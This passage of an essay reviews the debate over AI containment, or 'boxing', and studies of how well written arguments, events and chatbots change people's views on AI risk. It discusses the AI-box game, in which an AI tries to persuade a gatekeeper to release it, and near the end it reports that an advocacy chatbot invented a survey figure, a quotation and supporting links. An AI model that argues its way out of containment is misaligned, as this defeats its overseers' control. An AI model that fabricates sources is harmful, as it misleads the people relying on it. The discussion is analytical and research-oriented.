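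One reader, answering from memory, said that Yudkowsky had played the box game twice and won both times, and that the community then mostly stopped talking about boxing and so put no pressure on AI companies to contain anything. This account left out three later games, two of which Yudkowsky lost. Another reader called this history inaccurate, saying that people broadly agreed a box wouldn't hold for long as AI improved, but disagreed about whether to use one in the meantime to gain months or perhaps years.

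The second account fits the record better, because Shulman, Bostrom and Armstrong all took containment seriously. But the first shows what an interested member could pick up from years of standard replies. The first account's claim about the companies is harder to judge, because they had commercial reasons to connect their models to the internet and a few thousand forum users probably wouldn't have stopped them.

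Developers now rely partly on containment for their current systems, and none of the main texts denied that it could help with such systems. The 2002 page grants that a box might work for an AI less intelligent than people, and "Creating Friendly AI" recommends automatic limits on growth for every self-improving system. Readers missed these concessions mainly because the short versions left them out.

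The evidence was also hard to contest. Nobody outside the secret games can check what the gatekeepers heard, and the aliens in the story are only as careful as their author made them. Published experiments on persuasion can produce results that complicate the argument. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), for example, one open conversation with a chatbot moved people's views on a universal basic income by 0.36 of a standard deviation. In the main experiment, a chatbot worked its arguments into people's other conversations over eight weeks. The researchers estimated this would change the vote by about one percentage point, an effect they couldn't distinguish from zero.

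These people weren't gatekeepers, but the results suggest that persuasion depends heavily on the setting. No one can learn from a secret game which features of the setting mattered.

### Alexander's experiment of 2016

If people send a link instead of arguing, it matters whether the text changes readers' minds. Alexander tested this on readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, inviting them to take part in a post titled *AI Persuasion Experiment* on 22 September 2016. He especially wanted people who knew nothing about AI risk or thought it was stupid.

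Alexander assigned each reader one of five essays by the last digit of their birth date. Four argued that AI was dangerous: a long post from the blog Wait But Why, a draft of Alexander's own *Superintelligence FAQ*, and essays by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, by the physicist Sean Carroll, was about whether we live in a simulation and served as a placebo. Alexander removed the authors' names, and 67 per cent of readers had no idea who had written the essay they read. About half the participants answered the questions before reading as well as after.

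The main measure in Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results* was readers' concern about AI risk, on a scale from 1 to 10. Concern reportedly rose by an average of 0.5 points. The AI essays raised it significantly more than the placebo did, but they did not differ significantly from one another. About two-thirds of the effect remained a month later.

Participants also rated separate steps of the argument. They rated the claim that a hostile superintelligence would defeat humanity 6.8 out of 10 before reading and 7.1 afterwards. They were more doubtful that a human-level AI would become superintelligent within a year, rating that claim 4.8 before and 5.2 afterwards. The standard replies mostly argue for the first claim, which these readers already tended to accept, but the second matters much more to how long a box would be useful.

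The sample was large but unusual. Only about 2 per cent of participants had never heard of the debate, and 60 per cent knew it at least fairly well. The 38 per cent with only a little familiarity became 0.8 points more concerned, which was not clearly different from the change among everyone else. The participants also liked Alexander's blog enough to read a long essay for him, and one of them suggested that some had changed their answers out of politeness. Those who skipped the first questions gave similar answers afterwards, so people weren't simply raising a number they had already written down, but this doesn't rule out politeness.

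A commenter pointed out that 3,627 people took the first survey and only 2,347 the second, a loss of 35 per cent. Alexander replied that dropout couldn't have caused the original rise, since he had measured it in a single sitting. The loss does weaken the finding about the following month, because people the essay annoyed may have been less willing to come back.

The experiment measured concern, not whether anyone understood why a box might fail, so it is only indirect evidence about the standard replies. One reader's complaint about Cantor's essay is more direct evidence. Cantor raised the objection that a clever AI would realise that making paperclips was a stupid goal, then asked readers why they thought so. This reader had never thought so, felt patronised and stopped reading. Cantor explained that most newcomers do raise that objection. Any text written for the usual newcomer will have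 this problem with readers who don't share the objections it assumes.

### Later tests

In 2024, the research group AI Impacts polled about 570 Americans and reported the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. In the main poll, one short argument for AI risk raised people's estimates of the chance of catastrophe by about 1.3 percentage points on average. Twenty per cent of people raised their estimates, 15 per cent lowered them and the rest did not change them. In the first small round, each argument came with counterarguments, and three times as many people lowered their estimates as raised them (21 against 7).

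The researchers' guess that the counterarguments caused the reversal is plausible, since the effect turned positive without them. FAQs list objections but always give the author the last word, so readers who move towards the author's view may be responding partly to that order. The poll was rough, though. A control argument that AI might contribute to music production ranked as the third most compelling.

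Experts seem harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 of them and gave each expert one of four passages at random. Three passages warned about dangerous technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article. None of them changed opinions significantly, but only 87 people got that far, about 22 per passage, so the survey could easily have missed an effect as small as Alexander's.

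Before reading anything, 35 per cent of Field's experts agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AIs more capable than people, 15 per cent agreed, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Field suggests that much scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. That may be partly true, but people who are already worried have more reason to read it, and most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a single fellowship programme.

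A live event produced larger changes. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed a Harvard audience before and after an event that consisted of a 13-minute talk by Soares on the book, a 35-minute conversation in which Kestin raised counterarguments, and audience questions. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, it rose by 12 points, and nobody lowered their estimate. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

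The event had no control group, and the speaker helped to write the study. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and there was no later survey. The gap between newcomers and experts is based on very few people. The arguments may answer the first objections better than the later ones, or the experts may have already heard them.

Tests on the wider public give less support for opening with extinction. *AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people, in which existential risk did worst in every demographic group and risks to jobs and children did best. In the polling firm Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), citing the warnings of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. Both groups supported the proposed policies whether or not they worried about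 catastrophe. AI Impacts had also found that expert opinion was the least effective of its arguments, which counts against a wiki sentence that relies on what people regard as likely.

The newest replacement for the FAQ is a chatbot. In *We’ve automated x-risk-pilling people*, MikhailSamin (2025) announced one that answers whatever objection a visitor types in. MikhailSamin had spent years doing the same in person, with people ranging from Uber drivers to parliamentary staff. The first 24 ratings averaged 4.46 on a scale that runs up to "Completely changed my mind". They are very weak evidence that the chatbot changes minds, because few visitors rate a chatbot and some of those who did already agreed with it.

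A chatbot can answer a person's own version of Rogers's temporary limits or Cannell's sandbox, which a fixed page can't do. But titotal tried the chatbot and found that it had invented a survey figure, a quotation and the links to support them. MikhailSamin replied that such errors were rare and that most conversations were about the arguments. Another reader asked whether the same method could persuade people of something false, such as the dangers of vaccines. MikhailSamin shared that worry and had kept the chatbot's instructions private because of it, so outsiders can't inspect them. Each visitor also gets a different answer, so critics no longer have a single text to correct.
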